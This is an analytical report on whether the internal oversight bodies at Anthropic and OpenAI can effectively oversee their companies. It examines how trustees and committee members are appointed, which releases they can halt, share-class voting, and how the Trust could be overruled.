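# Trustees and safety committees inside frontier AI developers: how to judge whether they can oversee the firm

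## What an oversight body inside an AI developer is

An oversight body inside an AI developer is a group with a formal role in the company's governance whose job is to look after the public. It may be a trust that elects directors, a board committee, or a bloc of directors with its own mandate. This report calls all of these inside overseers. Separate organisations that examine a developer, such as evaluators, auditors and government institutes, are outside third parties, even when their staff work in the developer's offices.

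Two developers of the most capable AI systems have internal oversight bodies with substantial formal powers. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) elects most of the company's directors. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the Safety and Security Committee (the Committee) belongs to the nonprofit that controls the business and can halt the release of a model. Both bodies drew renewed attention in November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, noted that the listing came three years after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but its decision was reversed, so formal powers are only a starting point for judging whether a body can oversee its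 firm.

### Boards, duties and committees

Stockholders own a company and managers run it. The board of directors chooses the chief executive, supervises management, and makes or approves the largest decisions. In the post that introduced the Trust, Anthropic described three ties between directors and stockholders under ordinary company law: stockholders elect and remove directors, only stockholders can sue them for failing in their duties, and directors often receive part of their pay in shares. Legal scholars dispute whether directors may favour customers or the general public at the owners' expense. Anthropic took no side in that dispute, because its argument relied only on the fact that all three ties encourage directors to favour stockholders.

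A person who manages something for others has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act in their interest. Directors owe a duty of care, which obliges them to inform themselves and decide with diligence, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first. They usually owe these duties to shareholders. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He explained that even directors who thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum would have breached their duties by refusing an offer so far above the company's estimated worth. Directors of a nonprofit owe their duties to its mission. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) agreed with OpenAI, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe their duties to the nonprofit,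 its mission and its public beneficiaries. Some of them also sit on the board of the commercial company, so OpenAI promised to train them every year in the duties of each role.

A board committee is a smaller group of directors to which the full board delegates part of its work. Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, lets a board give a committee much of its own authority, but a board may also create a committee that only advises. Both kinds can have the same name. Unless an outside agreement prevents it, the board can take back the authority it delegated or change the committee's members.

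### Public benefit corporations and purpose trusts

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's commercial company. The directors of such a company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

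The law sets no weights for the three interests, so directors have wide discretion in balancing them. The public benefit corporation form gives legal cover to a director who wants to delay a profitable model, but puts very little pressure on one who would rather release it. Anthropic reached much the same view when it explained why it wanted something more, saying that the form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. There is also little experience to go on. The listed public benefit corporations that Boston 25 News named (the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software firm Veeva) are all far smaller than the AI developers, and nobody expects their products to cause a catastrophe.

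OpenAI's company directors have a stricter rule for safety and security questions, which the California Attorney General secured in the memorandum. They may consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns. At least on paper, this means they don't balance competing interests on these questions, but they still have to decide which questions count as safety questions.

The status is also easier to give up than it sounds. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation and had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025.

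In a trust, trustees hold property for others, usually beneficiaries who can sue them if they are careless. A purpose trust, which a Delaware statute allows, has a stated purpose instead of beneficiaries. Anthropic's Trust is one example, and its purpose mirrors the company's own, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped to draft the Trust. The Trust holds a special class of shares that carries votes for directors and has almost no financial value. Because a purpose cannot sue, the trust agreement gives the right to enforce the Trust to the company and to sufficiently large, long-standing groups of its stockholders. Members of the public, whom the Trust is meant to benefit, do not have that right.

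### The bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI

The Trust sits above Anthropic's board as a stockholder, which Anthropic called "a different kind of stockholder". It began in 2021 as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the company's first large investment agreement. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers attack the design to find its weak points. The present Trust dates from the close of the later Series C funding round, when the company created the special shares. The design provides for five trustees without a financial stake, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic wanted to prevent its leaders from putting being first to market above everything else. It said the Trust could, for example, make them evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks and secure those models against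 attack by states. It did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive and act through the directors they elect. Anthropic described the arrangement as an experiment and said it was not ready to offer it as an example to others.

The Committee sits in the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, and oversees safety across the Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's board created it in May 2024, the same month that co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike left. Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI's announcement of the Committee named no particular danger. At first the Committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was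 one of its four directors, according to OpenAI (2024). In September 2024 Altman left the Committee, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University became its chair, and it gained authority, along with the full board, to delay a launch, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California made the Committee part of their conditions for not objecting. It had to stay with the nonprofit and be able to halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general wanted to keep the financial interests of the business from diluting the safety mission.

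Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that it was unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee the company in this way. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business but appoints all its directors through special voting rights, so its control does not depend on its stake. The pool of people who fill these posts looks small. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was among Anthropic's first five trustees, joined OpenAI's Committee in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

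Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which is easy to confuse with the Committee. At the time of the October 2026 filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). Both are directors, who must balance profit and purpose like the rest of the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, says this board committee helps oversee model safety and security. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. In some cases the full board and the Trust must also approve it.

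### Which other developers have one

The safety frameworks that Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI published in 2025 include no comparable body and leave decisions about dangerous models to management.

- **Google.** Its Frontier Safety Framework sends the response plan for a model that reaches a warning threshold to internal councils, among them Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. Google's own executives and researchers sit on them.
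- **Microsoft.** Its Frontier Governance Framework leaves the final decision to executive officers or their delegates. A board committee on environmental, social and public policy matters also follows the company's work on responsible AI, as one subject among many.
- **Meta.** Its Frontier AI Framework has a leadership team approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards.
- **xAI.** Its Risk Management Framework provides for designated staff members to own particular risks.

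The boards of the three publicly traded companies on this list do have committees that oversee risk. But their members are ordinary directors with ordinary duties, and their job is to protect the firm from risk, which is different from protecting other people from the firm. Meta comes closest to an exception because its Oversight Board, which took its first cases in 2020 and is funded by a separate trust, can overrule the company on individual posts. However, it has no say over which models Meta trains or releases. This list can go out of date quickly, since a board can set up a committee at a single meeting.

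### Why put an overseer inside the firm

Anthropic gave the fullest argument for such a body, based on externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly and can negotiate terms that account for the effects on them. The general public has no contract with the company and so cannot negotiate compensation for harm, such as pollution from factories or the danger that banks pose to the financial system. Law and social norms partly address this problem in most such industries, but Anthropic held that they had yet to catch up with AI, whose possible harms extended to "fundamental threats to humanity". If directors answer only to stockholders, and the people at risk are not stockholders, then someone without that financial interest needs to help choose or check the directors.

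Competition makes the problem worse, because a delay does more commercial damage when a rival is about to launch. In the situation Sharma describes, the company has promised delivery and reserved the computing capacity, the safety team wants more tests, and the finance chief expects a shortfall in the quarter's results. Everyone involved may sincerely favour safety, but someone still has to insist on missing the target, and the people whose targets depend on the launch are badly placed to do that.

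The diagnosis seems right to most people who have looked at it, but the remedy follows less directly. Taking away a person's financial stake removes one motive for approving a risky release, but it doesn't give them the knowledge or courage to oppose one. Stokel-Walker reports that Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, made this point about the trustees when he called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The argument for the remedy also depends on the law lagging behind AI development, so there is less need for a privately chosen overseer where a legislature catches up.

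An overseer can restrain only its own firm, and if rivals carry on, the firm may lose its position by pausing without making anyone safer. Anthropic's founders hold that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, according to Morley and colleagues. That may well be true, but an overseer who accepts it without limit always has a reason to approve the next release. Much of the disagreement about inside overseers is about whether trustees or committee members can hold that belief and still refuse a release.

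### The third party in regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed adding a third party to the relationship between regulator and firm, which they called tripartism. They argued that a regulator and a firm usually get better results by cooperating over years than by fighting every case in court, but that this closeness also lets the firm capture the regulator, so that officials start to serve the industry they supervise. They therefore wanted a public interest group to have all the information the regulator has, a place in its negotiations with the firm, and the same legal standing to sue or prosecute. The group could then expose a soft deal or go to court itself. They also wanted the group's position to be contestable, so that a rival could replace it if it grew lazy or too friendly.

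An inside overseer is an odd fit for the role of third party in tripartism. It has a seat at the table, and because it works within the firm, it may see more than any outside group could. But the firm designed it and picked its first members, no rival body can compete for its place, and it cannot prosecute anyone. Tripartism also assumes a regulator for the third party to keep honest, whereas the inside overseer at a frontier AI developer exists largely because its founders thought there was no such regulator.

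OpenAI's arrangement comes somewhat nearer to the model, because two attorneys general hold written commitments about the Committee, and the California Attorney General must hear in advance of any material change to its authority. Even so, the Committee remains part of the enterprise it oversees. (Ayres and Braithwaite had a separate proposal, enforced self-regulation, in which a firm writes its own rules and a public authority approves and enforces them.)

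### Six questions for judging one

Judging whether such a body can oversee its firm requires answering six questions, and the earlier answers limit how much the later ones matter.

1. Who appoints the overseers, and who can remove them? People who owe their seats to management will find it hard to use any power against it.
2. What can they stop, and who can overrule them? A right to halt a release differs from a right to choose directors who might halt it.
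3. What do they get to know? A veto is of little use to someone who learns of the danger after the launch.
4. How independent are they of the managers they watch, in money, in career and in daily contact?
5. Who can hold them to account if they do the job badly or not at all?
6. What have they actually done when safety and business pulled in different directions?

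## Who appoints and removes the overseers

Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors and most of the directors who supervise the company's managers. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit Foundation also elect their own successors, and they decide who sits on the Safety and Security Committee. The independence of the overseers at both companies therefore depends heavily on who chose the first of them and on whether anyone else has to approve later ones.

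### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after what the company described as a year of searching and interviewing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, cites a press report that the company's executives chose them. The two accounts differ little in practice, because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, both sat on the board. Someone inside the company had to make the first choice because there were no trustees yet to vote.

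The five were Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US; and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

The trustees have elected every later member themselves, in consultation with the company. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much weight the consultation carries, because the public record would look the same whether the trustees dropped every candidate the company disliked or the company never objected to anyone. The agreement that governs the Trust might make this clear, but it was still private in October 2026. That month, the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor loops (2026) worked through the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* and pointed out that the agreement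 could contain further rules about selecting trustees.

Trustees serve one-year terms. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who isn't doing the work. They also make each trustee depend on the others' votes every year, so a trustee who wants to confront the company when the rest do not could lose the seat without anyone having to explain why. Governors of the US Federal Reserve, by contrast, serve fourteen-year terms so that they need not worry about reappointment. Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, joined the Trust in July 2026, where he has much weaker protection of this kind.

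The table follows the Trust's membership from its announcement to October 2026.

| Date | Change | Trustees in office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces the first five | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano has left | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine, head of the think tank Center for a New American Security, joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
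| July 2026 | Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joins | 4 |

The Trust had its full five members for about three months, then fewer than five for the almost three years that followed. Stubbs filled one of two open seats (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Anthropic's amended prospectus still gives five as the intended number (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*).

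The known reasons for leaving are ordinary. Matheny wanted to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, Christiano took a government post, and Cuéllar became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. People who know enough to oversee an AI developer have many other job offers, sometimes from the developer itself, as in Cuéllar's case.

The gaps matter because the Trust did its most important work during them. When Anthropic announced each of the four directors whom the Trust has elected, the Trust had three trustees. On an issue that divided the three, two people would have been enough to decide who joined the board of one of the world's most valuable companies. (This assumes a simple majority vote.)

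The membership has also moved away from one of the fields Anthropic named at the start. Christiano was the only one of the first five who worked directly on the technical problem of making AI systems safe, and nobody with that profile has replaced him. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi judged that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, although Stubbs may change it somewhat. He has long advised the US government on defence and technology as a member of the scientific group JASON, and he has written about the difficulty of reproducing research done with AI.

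Shah is the only one of the first five trustees who remains. Trustees chose every other current member, so the company's original selection shaped the rest of the Trust only indirectly. Stockholders can change or end the Trust by a large enough vote, but that is different from being able to replace a trustee they dislike.

### The directors whom the Trust elects

Anthropic gave the Trust its power over the board in stages. The Trust would elect one director at first, then more as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic said it went slowly because a young company often works best with few parties to consult, and because the founders wanted to be able to correct an untried design before the stakes grew.

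The Trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent, in May 2024, although its forerunner had been due to elect one in 2023. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later, as Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reported. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined in February 2026, and Vas Narasimhan of Novartis joined that spring. Narasimhan's appointment gave the Trust's directors four of the seven seats, and Anthropic announced that they now made up a majority.

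That was well within the four years. It is less clear whether the Trust filled each seat as soon as it could, because the 2023 announcement gave the final deadline but not the dates or sums for the earlier steps. Anthropic's fundraising went far faster than most people expected, and investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Kahn. Anthropic may therefore have reached some funding milestones well before the Trust filled the seats tied to them.

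When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it didn't say who had elected him, and loops identified him as one of the Trust's directors by process of elimination. The Trust elects directors for the public's benefit, so it could at least tell the public which ones it elected.

All four directors the Trust chose had held senior posts in large businesses. Shah said the Trust chose Hastings for his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to addressing AI's effects on society, and Daniela Amodei praised Narasimhan for bringing more than 35 medicines through one of the most heavily regulated industries. There is a good case for choosing such people, because a director who has run a big company knows how managers present bad news to a board and is harder to impress or intimidate. But ordinary stockholders might well have elected the same four, so it is difficult to tell from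 the appointments alone what the Trust has added.

Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on 7 October, which left three directors from the Trust and three from the stockholders on the board, with the chief executive breaking ties. The Trust had gained its majority that spring and lost it within weeks. It then did not restore it for more than four months, while the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

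The Trust can remove the directors it elects. Nothing public suggests that it has used this power, and Kreps left of his own accord. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), replacing directors will become slower in the distant future, once most of the co-founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, because the board will then split into three groups that serve three-year terms. Companies adopt this arrangement to make hostile takeovers harder, since a newcomer has to win elections in two different years to gain a majority, but it protects a complacent board just as well.

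### The seventh director

Until the listing, common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to the board, and investors holding preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The new founders' share, Class F, carries 50.1% of the votes on every seat outside the Trust's group. According to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), each co-founder has one vote on how to use that share, and if they cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportion as the other stockholders' votes. Anthropic's first confidential draft of the filing left control with the Trust, and a later draft added the founders' share.

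The final arrangement also limits the Trust's control over one of its own seats, because the board's nominating committee must consent to the Trust's nominee for seventh director. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) leaves room for this exception by stating that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors.

Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, sits on its nominating committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. The Standard attributes Anthropic's exemption to the Trust's power over the board, while Legal 500 connects it with the founders' share. If The Standard is right, the Trust's own control allows a founder to sit on the committee that can turn down the Trust's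 nominee.

The consent rule has a reasonable defence. In commercial arbitration, each side often names one arbitrator and those two agree on a third, because both sides will accept a decision from someone they both trust. A seventh director acceptable to both the Trust and the rest of the board could play the same role. Directors also have an ordinary interest in refusing a colleague who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest the trustees missed.

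The Trust's majority depends on this one seat, because without it the Trust and the founders' side have three directors each. The committee cannot put forward its own candidate, but it can refuse the Trust's candidates, and the seat stays empty until it accepts one. If the trustees know they need the committee's consent, they are also likely to start with names the founders will like, so the Trust could end up freely choosing only three of the four directors it elects.

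### OpenAI's Committee

OpenAI's nonprofit has no stockholders or voting members, so its directors elect their own successors. These few directors also choose the members of the Committee and the board of the business it oversees.

The Committee's short history shows how freely the board can choose its members. In May 2024 the board first appointed Altman, its own chair Bret Taylor, and the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. After Altman left that September, the members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. Christiano joined in September 2026. The 2024 change was an improvement by almost any standard, but it didn't need the agreement of anyone outside OpenAI, and a change for the worse wouldn't have needed it either.

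The October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware protect the Committee's place and authority, but the attorneys general do not choose its members. Altman was on the Foundation's board when the agreements took effect, so he had a vote on who would oversee his company's safety even though he could no longer oversee it himself.

The agreements may also change. One observer told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure prevented it from selling shares at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to modify the agreements.

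OpenAI is also the best-known example of a self-electing board that could not keep its seats. In November 2023, the directors who had dismissed Altman still had the sole legal right to choose their successors, but they appointed people he would accept because nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft. The formal rules protected the directors from stockholders but not from employees who could leave together.

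### Choosing a method of appointment

Many charities and private universities let their trustees choose their own successors. This method suits an overseer that must resist commercial pressure, because people who want a product launched cannot threaten to remove the trustees, and buying the company does not give an investor control over them. But no outsider can replace trustees who have become passive or too friendly with the managers. Trustees also tend to recruit from their own circles. And no outside group loses its representative when a seat is empty, so there is little pressure to fill it, which may partly explain the Trust's record.

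Letting managers appoint the overseers is hard to defend except when the body is first set up. Managers know what expertise the company needs and can act fast, and a voluntary body would never exist without them. If they keep appointing members after that, they control who supervises them.

Stockholders at least have the motive and the money to replace overseers who do nothing. But most of the harm from a release would fall on other people, which is the problem Anthropic built the Trust to address. This objection is weaker for pension funds and index funds, which own shares in nearly every company and would lose along with everyone else if an AI system caused a disaster. Yet these funds hold small stakes in each company and rarely lead a campaign to change a board.

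A public authority has the best claim to act for the public, because voters can remove the officials who make the appointments. But public appointment also brings politics into oversight. A government that wants the most capable models for its armed forces, or wants its own companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, has a stake in the next release too. Governments can also be slow to fill posts, so seats may stay vacant. Lawmakers sometimes abandon this method. A regulator used to appoint the public-interest directors of the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to American mortgage lenders, but since a 2008 law the banks' members have elected them.

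A public authority can have the power to veto appointments without making them itself. The trustees of the IFRS Foundation, the body behind the accounting standards that companies use in most of the world, choose their own successors, but a board of securities regulators must approve each one. This closely resembles Anthropic's rule for the seventh director, except that public officials take the place of the nominating committee. For an overseer with a public mandate, public officials seem much better suited than the nominating committee to hold that veto.

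Outside nominators are the least tried of the options for AI developers. Scientific academies, universities or civil-society groups could propose candidates, and the trustees could choose among them. This would bring in candidates from outside the trustees' own circle and come closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's idea that a third party should have to compete for its place. Someone would still have to choose the nominators, and a university department that depends on a developer's grants or computing power is not a neutral source. The developer would also have to accept the risk that a nominee opposes building frontier AI at all.

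These methods combine fairly easily. A developer that wanted to keep a self-electing trust could let outside groups propose candidates, ask a public authority to confirm them, and set a deadline after which the authority fills the vacant seat itself. Of the three, the deadline would probably do the most good for the least disruption, because it leaves the trustees in charge as long as they act and removes any benefit someone might get from their delay.

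### Signs of trouble

A seat left empty for a few months is little cause for concern, because candidates need expertise and must be willing to hold no stake in the company. Anthropic needed a year to find its first five trustees. A longer gap, such as the eighteen months between Matheny's departure and Fontaine's arrival, suggests either that the body has trouble attracting people or that nobody minds it being small. The gap is more serious if the body makes its most important appointments in the meantime, as the Trust did.

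An empty seat among five trustees mostly adds to the work and influence of the other four, but an empty seat on an evenly split board, where the chief executive has the deciding vote, shifts power towards the chief executive, whom the board supervises. Anyone judging the Trust should therefore worry more about delays in replacing directors than about delays in replacing trustees.

Outsiders can tell that a company has missed a schedule only if it has published one. If Anthropic published the steps by which the Trust gained its seats and the date it filled each one, outsiders could tell whether the trustees were slow or the milestones were late. Anthropic could also publish a date by which the Trust means to fill an open seat, so that any delay would be visible.

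Consultation that works as a veto is the hardest of these problems to detect, because it leaves no record when candidates withdraw or the trustees never propose them. The clearest evidence against such a veto would be an appointment that the company had opposed. The next best would be a rule that lets the trustees go ahead after a fixed period even if the company objects. Anthropic could report each year how many nominees for the seventh director's seat the committee had refused and how long the seat had been empty, without naming any candidates.

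## What the overseers can stop, and who can overrule them

Even if Anthropic's trustees all agreed that a new model was too dangerous, they would have no general right to forbid its launch, because their main power is to choose directors. OpenAI's Committee could forbid a launch, but it does not choose the people who run the business.

### Four kinds of power

An overseer that chooses directors decides who will supervise the company but doesn't control their decisions. An overseer with a veto can stop a particular decision. If an overseer has only a right to be consulted, the company must ask for its opinion but can ignore it. If it has only a right to be notified, the company just has to tell it before acting.

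| Power | The Trust at Anthropic | The Committee at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing directors | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, though one of the four needs the nominating committee's consent | None; the Foundation's full board appoints the directors of the business |
| Vetoing a decision | Must approve some risk assessments under the Responsible Scaling Policy | Can require safeguards, and can delay or halt a release |
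| Being consulted | Changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy | Makes recommendations on safety and security practices |
| Being notified | Transfer of a sufficiently capable model, or of a majority of the shares | Briefings on safety tests before major releases |

The approval right in the Responsible Scaling Policy is the closest the Trust comes to a veto over a model. It applies only in some cases, and a majority of Anthropic's board could remove it against the trustees' wishes, because the board can change the policy after consulting the Trust. The trustees could then replace the directors they had elected.

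The notification rights come from Anthropic's certificate of incorporation (its founding document, also called its charter), as amended in September 2026. loops presumes their purpose is to give the Trust time to act through its directors. If Anthropic planned to hand a very capable model to another company, the trustees would hear about it beforehand and could ask their directors to force a board vote, but they could not block the transfer themselves.

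Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, and a company spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that this would stay true even once the trustees had elected most of the board. The directors can dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, but the trustees cannot order them to, because each director owes duties to the company and has to use their own judgement. The trustees can only choose directors they trust and replace those who disappoint them.

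The same distinctions apply to the company's power over the Trust. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote and must give the board's nominating committee advance notice. The committee has much more power over the Trust's nominee for the seventh director, whom it can veto.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's public offering closed on 20 November 2026, after investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares (Anthropic, 2026). Each share has one vote, but the company warned buyers that they would generally be unable to affect the result of any stockholder vote or board election (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). The table shows who holds that power.

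| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, co-founders, employees | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | None on general matters | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust, one share | Elects and removes four of seven directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that seven co-founders own, one share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
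| E | Employees other than those co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The general vote covers stockholder proposals and the three board seats outside the Trust's group. The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of that vote. If Class A shares cast 1,000 votes, the founders' share counts for about 1,004. If Anthropic doubles the number of Class A shares, it counts for about 2,008. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that selling more stock therefore never dilutes the founders' control.

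Any four of the seven members can decide how Founder LLC votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, though Libnanews reports that some decisions need a larger majority. Dario Amodei therefore doesn't control the LLC's votes alone. If the founders deadlock, those votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose six founders remained and divided three against three on a proposal that 60% of Class A votes supported. The LLC's votes would also split 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass with 60% of the total. Public stockholders could therefore decide a vote only when the founders deadlocked. Even then, the founders' own Class A shares would count, and Financial Express listed each founder with more than 240 million in September, including options and some other rights.

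The largest outside investors hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the stock and Google's at 13.4%, and Vonk puts the Public Benefit Fund's at 6.5%, so these shares make up more than a third of the company. A Class N share usually becomes a voting Class A share when its holder sells it to an unrelated buyer, but the founders' votes increase to match.

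Business partners can still put pressure on Anthropic by other means. Several of them supply its chips or computing capacity, and Zinner describes contracts that set the conditions for financing and the consequences of unpaid rent. He adds that these rights aren't evidence that any supplier has used them to influence the company. At OpenAI, Microsoft had no seat on the board that dismissed Altman, but TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that it was among those who pressed for his return.

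Anthropic uses only one of the exemptions that Nasdaq allows a controlled company, the one for its nominating committee. Financial Express reports that independent directors make up a majority of the board and all of its audit and compensation committees. Nasdaq also exempts controlled companies from having to keep an independent board majority and an independent compensation committee, so Anthropic could give up both later and still comply with Nasdaq's rules.

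### Counting votes on a board of seven

Suppose the Trust's directors want to stop a release and the three directors elected by the general vote want to go ahead. The founders can now decide who fills all three of those seats, so it is safer to count the three together. They might not agree in practice, since one of the seats belonged to an investors' representative before the listing.

| Board | Votes to stop | Votes to go ahead | Result |
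| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seats filled, Trust's four directors united | 4 | 3 | The board stops the release |
| All seats filled, seventh director sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |
| One Trust seat empty, Trust's three remaining directors united | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| One Trust seat empty, one of the three sides with the founders | 2 | 4 | The release goes ahead |

The Trust loses the vote if even one of its directors dissents. An empty seat would also prevent its directors from acting without the rest of the board. Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of the full board, which is four directors out of seven, must attend a meeting before the board can decide anything. Four united directors could therefore meet and act without the others, but three could not.

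A tied motion normally fails, so a tie blocks a model's release if managers need the board's approval, but allows it if they may go ahead unless the board objects. Under the September 2026 certificate, however, the chief executive broke ties, so a tie would have allowed any release he favoured under either rule.

According to loops, he could cast his deciding vote only if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He would presumably have had a conflict if the board was voting on whether to dismiss him. With one Trust seat empty, a motion to dismiss him would fail 3–3 if he voted as an ordinary director and pass 3–2 if he abstained.

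It is unclear whether this tie-break survived the listing. Anthropic adopted a new certificate when it listed, and Delaware law allows a director extra voting power only if the certificate provides for it, so the rule lapsed unless Anthropic wrote it in again. Libnanews's account of the final prospectus explains how the founders resolve a deadlock among themselves, but not how the board resolves one. If the rule is gone, the Trust still loses its majority when one of its seats is empty, but the chief executive no longer gets the deciding vote.

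Anthropic could remove much of the danger by adopting a rule that if directors tie on a safety question, the model stays unreleased until a majority approves it. The other directors would then gain nothing from leaving a Trust seat empty, because three Trust directors voting together could still block a release.

### How the Trust can be overruled

Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the Trust gained more board seats, because Anthropic expected that over time the design would need less correction and a bad correction would be more harmful.

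The failsafe soon became the main reason for doubting the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. TIME examined whether Amazon and Google, which had provided most of the company's recent funding, could use the failsafe to rewrite the Trust's rules. Amazon's and Google's stock now has no general vote, which removes the most obvious version of that worry.

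*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the certificate, reported that changing its provisions on the Trust required both a special stockholder vote and the support of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so once the Trust had elected three of them, nobody could have amended those provisions without the support of at least two Trust-elected directors. But the certificate did not contain the agreement that governs the trustees, and the post warned that stockholders might be able to change the Trust through that agreement instead.

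The September 2026 version was similarly protective. According to loops, it contained no way for stockholders to override the Trust. Turning Class T stock into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. Delaware law also normally gives a class of shares a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. For these reasons, loops concluded that any mechanism for dissolving the Trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was private at the time. A second private document, the Voting Agreement, may have limited whom the Trust could elect.

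After reading the October prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees hold Class E shares, which vote on limited matters like this one, and nearly all of the Class E votes are allocated in proportion to the stock that employees have pledged to charity. If thezvi is right, the power to overrule the Trust has moved from investors to people who work at the company.

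This protects the Trust from a hostile investor, but not necessarily from the managers it exists to restrain. That depends on the voting rule. If employees vote as a separate group, they can block an override that the founders want. If their votes are added to the founders', the founders might need only a fairly small share of the staff to pass it.

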